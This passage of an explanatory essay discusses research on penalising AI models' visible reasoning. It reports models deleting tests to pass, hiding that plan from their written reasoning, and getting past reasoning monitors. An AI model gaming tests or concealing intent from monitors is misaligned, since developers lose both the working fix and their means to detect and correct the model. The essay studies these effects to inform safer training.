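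Biddulph suggests that the model began by making honest attempts and sometimes gave up and deleted the tests. The penalty eliminated responses in which the model said it would do this, but not those in which it drifted from an honest attempt into deleting the tests without saying so. The model never learned to skip the attempt, because that would have required it to start by writing about the forbidden plan. On this account, which Biddulph calls speculative, the long attempt is a true vestige because it once helped to solve the problem and now does nothing.

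Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which pressure on a model's written reasoning made hacking-related words 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. Anyone judging the repair by counting those words would have wrongly concluded that hacking was declining.

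Training that involves the reasoning does not always make it hide misbehaviour. OpenAI discovered that, in some of the training for its recent models, it had accidentally let the grading models see the reasoning as well as the answers. It presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. A grader that only sees the reasoning may put much less pressure on it than one that penalises particular statements in it.

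Hiding a plan is also harder when the model must write it down. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's model can often get past monitors that read its reasoning, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Penalties on reasoning are therefore most likely to backfire where cheating, such as deleting a test, is simple enough to need no written plan.

Penalizing the visible sign of a flaw removes the flaw only if the model cannot easily have the flaw without the sign. Otherwise, the flaw remains and the developer loses the sign that revealed it. It is safer to repair the task so that cheating no longer earns reward, and to leave the reasoning unpenalized so the developer can use it to check whether the repair worked. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google similarly uses warnings from its monitors to find and fix weaknesses in its training tasks, but avoids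 training its models directly against those monitors.
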